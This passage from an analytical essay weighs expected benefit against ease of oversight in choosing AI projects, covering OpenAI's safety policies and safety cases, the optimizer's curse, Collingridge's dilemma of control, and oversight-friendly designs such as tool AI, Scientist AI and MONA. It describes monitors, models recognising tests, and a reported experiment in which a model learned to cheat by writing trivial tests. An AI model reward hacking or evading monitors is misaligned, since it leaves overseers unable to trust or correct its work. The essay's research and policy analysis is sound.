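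The order flips at 1,010, so the developer would have to bear just over half of the loss, 50.5%, before it preferred the system that is better for society. Courts or regulators could do this by making developers pay for more of the damage. A rule on oversight would be another way, and it has the advantage of applying before the accident, since a company may not be able to pay for a very large loss afterwards.

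The direction of the error also depends on who gets the benefit. If the developer received only a tenth of the benefit and bore a tenth of the loss, the agent would be worth −1.5 to it and the checkable system 2.55, so its choice would match society's. The error comes from the gap between the developer's share of the gains and its share of the losses, and a company that keeps most of the gains from a risky system has the most reason to underrate oversight.

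A minimum bar doesn't automatically solve this. If the developer sets the bar according to how much risk is acceptable to the company, the same 1,800 units are left out again. The bar has to include harm to outsiders, or someone other than the developer has to set it.

### Minimum bars in developers' policies

The minimum bar is the closest of the four rules to frontier developers' safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies under which a developer stops development or deployment if its safeguards can't manage the risks. These conditions apply to individual systems, so the developer is free to choose among the systems that meet them.

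OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how such a bar works. It covers abilities that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Once a model reaches a "High" level of such an ability, OpenAI must not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the more dangerous "Critical" level, safeguards must also be in place during development. An internal group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and its listed criteria don't include the model's benefit. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

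This sets a threshold for risk rather than for oversight. To show that a model won't cause severe harm by itself, staff can argue that people and other AI systems would detect and stop it. They can also argue that the model lacks the necessary abilities, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, or that its restricted permissions make the harm impossible. A model could in principle pass with weak oversight if one of the other arguments were strong enough.

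OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, partly because OpenAI's safeguards would then do less to reduce the total risk. It must first confirm what the competitor has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

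### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a requirement that applies earlier, while a model is still in training. A developer would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

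Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. A safety case therefore supports a yes-or-no decision about one system, but doesn't show which of two acceptable projects a developer should put first.

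卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the guidelines in detail. The documentation has to cover three areas, which correspond roughly to different terms in the formula:

- Alignment, which lowers q. Staff and automated tools review the training data and repair tasks that a model could pass by cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
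- Containment, which mainly lowers L. The company isolates the model behind several layers of security, keeps attacking those layers to find weaknesses, and stores tamper-proof records of what its agents do.
- Monitoring, which raises r. Monitors should catch nearly all misbehaviour of known types, and staff have a deadline for responding to high-priority alerts. If nobody responds in time, the run pauses automatically.

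凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) mentions a requirement that staff be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data or scoring another model's answers, so that they can remove its effects. This bears directly on correctability, and would help with an automated AI researcher if later models came to depend on its work.

The guidelines also call for another member of the team to write a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the safety case, and for the people running the training to respond to it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist, and a research head or vice president, then review the case, and each can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run are held accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incident. Staff also need a plan ready for pausing every affected run if they discover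 a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

Giving each reviewer a veto makes approval harder to get than a majority vote would. Suppose there are three reviewers, and each would wrongly approve an unsafe run 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would approve it only 2.7% of the time. But they would also stop more safe runs. If each wrongly vetoed 10% of those, together they would block about 27%. In practice, the reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company, so their errors are probably far from independent, and they would approve an unsafe run more than 2.7% of the time.

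### What the guidelines leave open

The most important gap is that the guidelines, as 卜 reports them, specify the kinds of evidence a team must provide, but not how much risk is acceptable or what share of misbehaviour the monitors must catch. In the worked example, the agent is approved if the required r is 0.4 and rejected if it is 0.9. So two companies could follow the same guidelines and make opposite decisions about the same run.

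OpenAI acknowledges that this is unfinished. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The requirement to catch known types of misbehaviour reflects the same difficulty, since a monitor may miss a type nobody has seen before.

Whether reviewers may consider a run's value also matters. If the chief scientist accepts weaker evidence for a very promising model, the company is in effect using a weight, even though its documents describe a bar. Leaders responsible for both research progress and safety will find it hard to avoid making such exceptions. Holding them accountable for incidents gives them a reason to be careful, but they may also be held accountable for delays.

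All the people with a veto work for OpenAI. The guidelines give auditors and internal oversight bodies access to the safety cases, and commit OpenAI to publishing findings after serious incidents. But dissent inside the company still depends on whether employees feel free to object. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that former colleagues have become afraid to speak. They wrote it after OpenAI dismissed them, and Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. The letter gives only their side, but if they are right about the effect on staff, dissent reports will be less useful.

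OpenAI has continued to develop these rules. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a stricter standard to the UN Security Council on September 23. He said developers should put off training a model unless they can make an "extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control*.

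OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, would extend the minimum bar to other developers. It proposes limits, which would change over time, on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a developer that failed a check would have to stop. But a check may stop nobody if it has no stated pass mark, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that the first check would concern monitorability and that OpenAI has specified neither the threshold nor the evidence needed to pass.

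Whether a model passes can depend on those details. A check that required the monitorability of OpenAI's earlier models might have stopped GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is less revealing, but a check set at Astra's level would let it through.

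## The argument from unreliable estimates and irreversible mistakes

A developer that trusts its forecasts has little reason to let a rule about oversight overrule them. The main argument for such a rule therefore starts with the forecasts:

1. Estimates of the benefit of new AI systems are unreliable.
2. They are least reliable where oversight is weakest, because oversight supplies much of the evidence for them.
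3. Some mistakes are impossible to undo.
4. So developers should rank projects by ease of oversight instead of by estimated benefit.

The three premises have good support, but they support something weaker than the conclusion.

### Why the best-looking project disappoints

A developer has no track record for automated AI researchers, so it has to guess how often one will succeed, what its discoveries will be worth and what could go wrong. Some guesses will be too high and others too low, but the errors won't cancel out over many projects, because the developer builds only the projects that look best.

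Smith and Winkler (2006) explained why in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose a company compares three projects that are all worth exactly zero. The errors in its estimates average zero and have a standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of one unit. The company picks the project with the highest estimate, which is probably too high. On average that estimate is 0.85, so the company gets 0.85 units less than it expected, even though its estimates were unbiased.

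The average disappointment grows with the number of candidate projects. With 30 projects, it is about twice the standard deviation of the errors in the estimates, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay by the blogger lukeprog. If those errors had a standard deviation of 40 units, the chosen project would fall short of its estimate by about 34 units on average if the developer chose among three projects, and by about 80 if it chose among 30.

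Real projects differ in value, which makes the effect smaller, but by less than the original paper reported. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, when three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published, and the company picks the best option 73% of the time. When the values are three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.07 and the company picks the best option 98% of the time.

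Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the developer would have expected of such a project before studying it. Suppose the true values of comparable projects average 50, with a standard deviation of 20. If the values and errors follow the usual bell curve, Bayes' rule gives:

corrected estimate = 50 + w × (estimate − 50), where w = 20² / (20² + error²)

Suppose a developer estimates the research agent's benefit at 100, with an error of 40. Then w is 400/2,000, or 0.2. The correction keeps a fifth of the agent's 50-unit lead over the average, so the corrected estimate is 60. The developer estimates a checkable system's benefit at 80, with an error of 10. Here w is 400/500, or 0.8, and the corrected estimate is 74. The checkable system now ranks above the agent because the developer had much better evidence for its estimate.

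Companies already make corrections of this kind. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, developed one for product experiments, and in evaluations at Meta it reduced the bias more than existing methods did. A company that runs many similar experiments can work out a prior from past results. A frontier developer would have more trouble doing this, because it chooses a research direction far less often and its earlier projects may have little in common with the next one. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) cautions that the correction removes the bias only if the prior is right.

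A bigger gap in the argument is that unreliable estimates don't by themselves favour systems that are easier to oversee. If both estimates in the example had an error of 20, w would be 0.5 for each, and the corrected figures would be 75 for the agent and 65 for the checkable system. The developer should expect less from the agent than it first thought, but should still build it. Correction changes the order only when some estimates are less reliable than others, so the argument depends heavily on the second premise.

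### Whether weak oversight makes estimates worse

Suppose a developer tests the proof system and the research agent on 1,000 tasks each. A program counts the valid proofs, so the developer knows the proof system's success rate on such tasks to within a few percentage points. Reviewers have to read the agent's reports, and they accept 73%. They know they accept about 95% of sound reports, but not what share of unsound ones they accept. The agent's true success rate is 71% if they accept 20% of the unsound reports, but 37% if they accept 60%.

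Another 10,000 tasks wouldn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty is about how reliable the reviewers are. The estimate also tends to be too high, since every unnoticed failure counts as a success. Smith and Winkler's correction assumes that estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, so it would probably be too small for a system like this.

A commenter on lukeprog's essay gives an example of how noisy estimates can mislead when there are many of them. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labelled with an estimate of their contents. One box is labelled 50, and that estimate is almost exact. The estimates for the other nine can be wrong by as much as 20 coins, and the highest is 60. Those nine boxes each contain 45 coins, so a person who picks the box with the highest label gets fewer coins than one who picks the box with the reliable label. A developer choosing between one well-tested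 project and nine speculative ones is in a similar position.

Still, a developer can know that a system's work is correct without knowing what it is worth. The proof system might produce a thousand flawless proofs that nobody needs. If customers pay a lot for the agent, that is some evidence of its value, but customers who can't check the work either may overpay for years, as patients might with the medical adviser whose errors take years to appear. Developers also can't learn much about future demand or a competitor's prices from verification or monitoring.

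The premise therefore holds for part of the uncertainty, and mostly for verifiability. Monitorability helps somewhat, for example by revealing that an agent cheated to get its results. Correctability adds hardly any evidence about benefit, since staff who can switch a system off in seconds may still have no idea how valuable it is. If correctability belongs in the ranking, it must be because some mistakes are permanent.

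Estimates of oversight are noisy too, and the optimizer's curse applies to whatever estimate a developer uses to choose between options. Suppose that staff typically catch 70% of serious misbehaviour in systems of a certain kind, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between systems. A team reports 92% for its own system, from a test with an error of 10 points. The corrected estimate is 81%, so a system that seemed to pass a 90% threshold probably fails it. OpenAI's findings on how well models control their reasoning, which changed between March and November 2026, suggest that real errors can be at least this serious.

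Developers can test oversight by planting known errors in a system's work and counting how many the reviewers catch. This takes days, while the benefit of a research agent may take years to show. The results are less trustworthy if the model recognises the test, but a developer can usually still get more evidence before launch about the catch rate than about the value of future discoveries.

### Collingridge and the dilemma of control

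A wrong estimate does limited harm if the developer soon finds the mistake and can reverse it. This idea is central to *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), in which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what he called the dilemma of control. People can easily change a technology early in its life, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know about the harms, but "control has become costly and slow".

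The two halves of the dilemma have a common cause. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many effects of a technology become evident only when people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. These same steps make the technology hard to change.

Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve this, because people often make decisions about technology in ignorance, which is worse than ordinary risk. A gambler at a roulette wheel knows every possible outcome and its probability, but the early designers of a technology may not be able to list the outcomes. He thought a rational decision doesn't need a complete justification in advance, but should leave people able to discover that they were wrong and do something about it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) traces this outlook to the philosopher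 Karl Popper, who held that science advances by exposing errors in theories.

Public bodies have reached similar conclusions. The first of the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which are drawn from case studies, is to acknowledge and respond to ignorance as well as to uncertainty and risk.

Collingridge described several qualities that keep a technology under control:

- Corrigibility is how easily people can find and correct a particular error. It is close to correctability, but it also includes finding the error.
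- Control cost is what it costs to apply a remedy once a decision has proved mistaken. If nobody can estimate this in advance, Collingridge advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost.
- Insensitivity to error means that people discover and fix a mistake quickly, and that even the wrong choice turns out almost as well as the right one would have.
- Keeping options open means having several technologies available, so that nobody depends entirely on one. A system of many small units leaves more choices than a few very large ones.

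These qualities apply to AI fairly directly. An agent's permission to send emails is easy to reverse, because staff can withdraw it in minutes. A flawed training method is hard to correct once a series of later models has relied on it. A company that runs all its products on a single model has fewer options if the model has a fault, because the fault affects every product at once.

Collingridge's examples of inflexible technology, in this book and a later one, include nuclear power, system-built high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle. Each has some combination of long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A nuclear power station takes years and a great deal of money to build, and it needs supporting facilities such as uranium enrichment plants. By the time its owners learn that it was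 a poor choice, they cannot recover most of the cost. Collingridge thought breeder reactors, which produce new nuclear fuel as they run, were even less flexible, and he argued in 1983 that research on them should stop.

The energy industry also fell into what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Planners assumed high growth in demand, just in case, and expanded supply to meet it. Consumers responded by using more electricity, which seemed to confirm the forecast. Because the planners worried mainly about supplying too little, another large power station looked safer than smaller plants or energy efficiency. An AI developer could fall into the same circle by ordering computing power for a million agents in case demand is high, then loosening its checks on the agents to keep the machines busy.

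Frontier AI shares several features with these technologies. Training runs, for example, are costly, last for months and require specialised data centres. But a finished model is much more flexible than a reactor. The developer can restrict it, withdraw it or go back to an earlier version, at least until customers and newer models come to depend on it. Collingridge calls that later stage entrenchment.

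Collingridge accepted that flexible systems can be more expensive. Large, inflexible systems may be cheaper per unit when they work, so a society that prefers small, adaptable ones gives up economies of scale. Five narrow AI systems might well cost more to train and maintain than one general model that does all five jobs. *Entrapment in large technology systems* (2000) still concludes that technology policy should give much more attention to keeping infrastructure reversible and adaptable.

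Genus and Stirling are sympathetic to Collingridge but find several weaknesses in his theory. He doesn't say who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over more powerful interests. He also pays too little attention to how institutions work. His preference for small steps fits badly with problems such as climate change, which seem to call for urgent, large-scale change. Genus and Stirling point out that small steps can add up to radical change, but they admit that the tension remains.

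Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, object that Collingridge is vague about what counts as "early" and "late", and that people who took his criteria seriously might stop developing new technologies altogether. Strict priority for oversight has the same flaw, because it ranks building nothing first. To avoid this, a developer needs some idea of how much benefit is worth giving up for flexibility.

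### What flexibility is worth

Economists had put a value on flexibility several years before Collingridge's book. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considered whether to develop an area of wilderness when nobody yet knows how much it will be worth in its natural state. Society can use what it learns in the meantime only if it waits to develop the land. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

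For example, an irreversible AI project might have a 0.6 probability of gaining 100 units and a 0.4 probability of losing 100. Its expected benefit is 60 − 40, or 20. A correctable version with the same probabilities gains only 70 if it goes well, because the safeguards slow it down, but loses only 10 if it goes badly, because staff shut it down early. Its expected benefit is 42 − 4, or 38, which is higher even though the potential gain is 30% smaller. The two versions would have the same expected benefit if the correctable one kept only 40% of the gain, since 0.6 × 40 − 4 is also 20.

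The developer might also be able to wait for a test that reveals the outcome in advance. It would then build the irreversible project only in the good case, and its expected benefit would rise from 20 to 60. A perfect test is therefore worth 40 units, minus any benefit lost to the delay, while a test that reveals nothing has no value. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows more generally that the option value can't exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole.

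According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Defenders of correctability tend to concentrate on irreversibility, but learning matters just as much. The correctable project loses only 10 units because staff notice that it is failing. If they never noticed, it would lose the full 100, and its expected benefit would be only 2. At a detection rate of 50%, its expected benefit is 20, the same as the irreversible project's. An off switch is worth little if a company can't tell when to use it, so there is good reason to consider correctability together with verifiability and monitorability.

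The theory has limits. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back before an irreversible step applies more widely than economists had generally recognised, but that it can fail if people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. Hanemann adds that some of the conclusions change when partial development is possible. AI developers often have this option, since they can train a small model first or release a system to a few hundred users. Arrow and Fisher themselves concluded only that an efficient policy would generally involve some restriction of the activity, not that society should avoid every irreversible step.

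### Why not put all of this into the calculation?

The examples so far are a problem for anyone who wants to replace expected benefit, because they still rely on it. The corrected estimates of 60 and 74 are expected benefits, as are the 20 and 38 in the option-value example. A Bayesian could therefore accept all three premises and still see no need for a special rule, as long as the calculation of expected benefit corrects noisy estimates and includes the value of learning.

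Collingridge would have rejected this. Genus and Stirling report that he regarded Bayesian methods as deeply misleading because they turn ignorance and disagreement into a single set of probabilities. The criticism is a fair warning about false precision, but it doesn't show that developers can do without probabilities. A company that refuses to estimate the chance of an accident still has to decide whether to build the system. If it goes ahead, it acts as if the chance were low enough, and that assumption is harder to see without an estimate.

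A more practical problem is that the correction depends on a prior nobody can check. In the earlier example, the checkable system led 74 to 60 because the true values of comparable projects had a standard deviation of 20. The agent would lead again if the standard deviation were above about 46. At a standard deviation of 60, the corrected figures would be 85 for the agent and 79 for the checkable system. The agent would also win if the developer kept the standard deviation at 20 but believed that research agents in particular average more than 67.5 units.

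A team that wants to build the agent could sincerely defend either assumption, since research on AI might vary that much in value and research agents might be better than other projects. Commenters on lukeprog's essay raised related concerns. One objected that the correction only produces new estimates, and another wasn't sure which prior to use.

A company can set a rule before anyone knows which project it will block, and a rule is also easier to check. A reviewer can find out whether staff caught 90 of 100 planted errors, but has no comparable way to tell whether the right standard deviation is 20 or 60. These two advantages are the best reply to the Bayesian objection. Anyone who gives this reply accepts that expected benefit is the right aim, and defends the rule as a safeguard against people who calculate badly or have a stake in the answer.

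A strict oversight rule is worth having only if it prevents more harm than the benefit it blocks. Suppose it stops ten projects, nine of which would have produced 20 units of benefit each. The rule is worthwhile only if the tenth would have caused more than 180 units of harm. An agent that can damage critical computer systems might well cause that much, but a program that summarises meetings is unlikely to. A general distrust of estimates therefore isn't enough to justify a strict rule for every project.

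### The cost of delay

Waiting can also do permanent harm. If a developer delays a system that would have found a cure, patients die who could have been saved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, has made the most detailed recent case against delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and Bostrom argues that such a system might prevent most of those deaths.

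Bostrom's simplest model compares life expectancies. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence with a probability x of killing everyone raises average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live after a successful launch. If they had 60 years left instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%.

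Bostrom then lets the risk fall as safety research progresses. In most versions of the model, the best delay is no more than a few years. An early launch is better when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and also when it is very fast, because a short wait is enough. Long delays make sense mainly when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but still worth waiting for.

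In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Haggstrom points out that Bostrom's model counts only people alive today. It also assumes that people would gamble their lives for a longer life expectancy, which Haggstrom thinks most would refuse to do. He argues that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking that risk. Bostrom acknowledges in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a decision about what is best overall would have to consider other important factors.

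Relying on average life expectancy is another weakness. By the same arithmetic, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would be acceptable if the other 4% then lived for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Few people would accept that trade, so average life expectancy can't be the only thing that matters.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants a much longer wait. In July 2026, it called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group would slow research, require more transparency from AI companies and spread power across more companies and countries.

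Oversight ranking is a smaller change than either an immediate launch or a delay until 2040, because it affects the order in which a developer builds its systems. Suppose it delays by a year a medical research system that would prevent 1% of all deaths. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620,000 more people would die. On a simple count of lives, the delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about one in 13,000. That is a small reduction in risk for a system that might escape human control. A narrow program that proposes drug molecules for laboratory testing may pose no such risk, in which case delaying it would only lead to more deaths.

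Irreversibility alone doesn't settle which way to decide, because lives lost while a developer waits can't be recovered, just like those lost in a catastrophe. But a developer that waits can change its mind next month, whereas a large enough catastrophe would end everyone's chance to correct anything. This is a reason to give catastrophes extra weight, but not to ignore the lives that forgone cures would have saved.

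Bostrom's argument also relies on oversight more than the comparison with surgery suggests. For many settings of his model, the best plan is to reach the dangerous capability quickly and then pause before full deployment, often for months or a few years. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system. In one version of the model, they test the system repeatedly, and each test fails with probability equal to the system's true risk. The better the results, the sooner the developer launches.

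Such tests can rule out the worst systems but not much more. A system with a 95% risk passes only 5% of the time, but one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80%, so passing is little help in distinguishing those two. Bostrom stresses that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to let the results affect their decision. A plan to hurry and then pause won't work if nobody can interpret the results, or if the system is too entrenched to pause.

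The model also gives some support for building safer medical systems first. If death rates were about to fall sharply for other reasons, people could wait longer for superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a 90% drop in age-related decline within five years, after which it might make sense to postpone the launch for 50 years. If narrow systems with checkable results could deliver even part of that improvement, putting them first would save lives and reduce what people lose by waiting for the more dangerous system.

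### The version that survives

These objections show that ease of oversight should not have strict priority over expected benefit. If the correctable project in the option-value example kept only 30% of the gain, it would be worth 14 units and the irreversible one 20, but a developer following strict priority would still choose the correctable one. The three premises justify giving up some benefit for better oversight, but not an unlimited amount for the slightest improvement.

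For projects whose failures would be small or easy to reverse, the premises support a better calculation of expected benefit. A developer should lower its more speculative estimates, add the value of being able to learn and change course, and then rank projects by the result. This will often favour the system that is easier to oversee, but when it favours one that is harder to oversee, the developer should build that one.

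A minimum bar is justified for projects that could cause large and irreversible harm, because developers have the least experience with them and one wrong approval can do more harm than many wrong refusals. The bar should rise with the size of the possible loss, including losses to outsiders, and should cover correcting problems as well as detecting them. Reviewers should also adjust the measured catch rate for noise, as in the example where a reported 92% became 81%.

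A high benefit estimate shouldn't lower the bar for oversight, because the estimate itself may be wrong. But a project that falls short could still qualify later, in a narrower form or with better safeguards, and the developer should count what is lost by waiting when it decides how much to spend on improving oversight. The hardest case is a system that could save many lives, has no narrower substitute and stays below the bar for years. Someone then has to decide how many expected deaths from delay are acceptable to avoid a catastrophe of unknown probability, and the argument from unreliable estimates can't settle that.

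## AI designs proposed because they are easier to oversee

Developers have to choose between expected benefit and ease of oversight less often if they can build a system that does most of the same tasks and is easier to oversee. Researchers have proposed several such designs since 2012. Some restrict what a system does, while others leave it free to act but change how it learns or what checks its actions.

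### Advice and separate services

One way to restrict an AI system is to let it give advice and leave every action to people. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, called this "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He was criticising the institute, which hoped to make a superintelligent agent safe by giving it the right goals. His example of a safer design was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, ask for another or ignore it.

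Karnofsky describes both a tool and an agent as first calculating which action would score best on some measure. The tool then explains the calculation to a person, whereas the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in almost any software, and so could leave out the action. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend how to collect the data. People could let it collect some kinds of data on its own once experience had shown that this was safe.

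Limiting an AI to a tool that gives advice mainly improves correctability, because bad advice has no effect until somebody follows it. It helps much less when people can't judge the advice. The medical adviser in the earlier comparison of five systems is such a tool, and it still ranked fourth for both verifiability and correctability. A tool is also slower, because people have to review and carry out everything it recommends.

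In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed dividing work among many AI systems, an approach he called "comprehensive AI services". Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, and some services develop new ones. Together they could do anything a general agent could, but no single system would need to have all the abilities or pursue a long-term goal of its own. Microsoft's plan for domain-specific superintelligence also relies on specialized systems.

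Suppose a company uses separate AI services to design a better battery. One proposes materials, another predicts how they will behave, and two more look for dangers in the design. Staff can test each service separately, read what passes between them and replace one that fails. They can also limit the data a service receives, or restart it from a saved state so that it keeps no memory of earlier jobs. This arrangement improves all three kinds of oversight to some degree.

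The two critics help most if they make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of dangerous designs and their errors are independent, only 1% will get past both. If the company built both on the same model, they may miss the same 10%, in which case the second critic adds nothing. Drexler considers diversity among the systems essential for this reason.

Drexler argues that services need not be less efficient or less general than a single agent. But testing each service separately can miss failures of the whole system. If a job passes through five services that are each right 98% of the time, the result is right only about 90% of the time. Drexler also concedes that interacting services might behave like an agent, and that people could use them to build a dangerous one. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, which makes it hard to write a rule that permits only the services.

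### Predictions and proofs

An AI system could also be designed to have no goals in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such design, called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop it. One part of Scientist AI generates theories that could explain the available data. The other uses those theories to answer questions and gives each answer a probability. Training rewards the system for explaining data well rather than for pleasing people or achieving a result.

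A researcher might ask the system whether a drug will damage the liver, then ask for the reasons behind each step of the answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that the system's probabilities can also guide the choice of experiments, so scientific discovery doesn't need an agent. They recognise that a forecast can change what it describes, as when a prediction about an election influences voters. To address this, they propose having the system answer as if it didn't exist, or as if its answer could have no effect.

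The design should make the system easier to monitor, because its output includes explanations. Researchers can also check its probabilities. If the system assigns a 1% chance of harm to each of 10,000 actions, about 100 of them should turn out to be harmful. This check works poorly for the most serious risks, because researchers can't allow thousands of potentially catastrophic actions to test a one-in-a-million estimate.

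Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power because its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. They cite evidence that current systems, by contrast, become more prone to deception. But a real network only approximates the best solution, and an approximation can be good on average but bad on an unusual question. Their paper sets out a research plan, so it is still unknown how much performance such a system would give up.

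Developers that build agents anyway could also use a Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and the guardrail blocks nine of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would then have about 109 blocked actions to review, about 100 of them harmless, and one harmful action would still get through.

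Some researchers want a mathematical guarantee that an AI system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches with three components: a world model of how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof that a violation is impossible or an upper limit on the probability of one.

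For an insulin pump, the world model would describe how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification might require blood sugar to stay above a certain level. The verifier would show that, for any patient the model covers, the chance of blood sugar falling below that level is less than one in a million. The software that controls the pump could be an unreadable neural network, because the guarantee is about its effects on blood sugar. As with the proof system from the opening example, verifiability makes up for low monitorability.

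The guarantee depends on the world model and the specification being right. If there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, such as another drug the patient takes, the overall chance of failure could be as high as about 1%, despite the one-in-a-million proof. The model has to cover every effect that matters to the specification, though not the whole world. That may be feasible for a pump, but for an automated AI researcher, somebody would have to model how people use its discoveries and define which uses count as harm.

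Karnofsky had raised a similar doubt about proofs of safety, quoting a comment by Wei Dai, a computer engineer. Cryptographers still find mistakes in their security proofs, and in their definitions of security, after decades of practice. Dai expected proofs about general AI to be harder to get right.

### MONA: training an agent one step at a time

Developers could also keep the agent and change what it learns from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task strengthens the earlier steps that led to it. An agent can therefore learn to take a harmless-looking early step because it makes cheating possible later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is meant to prevent it even when the overseer can't recognise the cheating.

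The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each step earns a score based only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

score for a step = immediate reward + approval

The overseer approves each step based on how useful it expects the step to be later. The overseer may be a person, another model or a written formula, but it must judge the step without seeing its outcome. The agent can still learn long plans if each step makes sense to the overseer in advance.

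Suppose an honest first step earns 1 point immediately and leads to 0.6 points later, while a step that prepares a cheat earns 0.9 points immediately and leads to 1 point later. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the totals, 1.6 and 1.9, so it strengthens the step that prepares the cheat. MONA compares only the immediate rewards, 1 and 0.9, so it strengthens the honest step.

The researchers tested this in three environments. Two of them used language models, and in those both methods received the same rewards. In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The researchers prompted Gemini to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

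After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was cheating. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, so its program passed by returning the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten training runs per method, MONA models scored lower than the others on tests they wrote themselves but higher on a separate set of high-quality tests. The cheat appeared during training under both methods, but only ordinary reinforcement learning strengthened it.

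The second environment used invented loan applications. The model had to summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded decision matched nationality every time but the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4 points.

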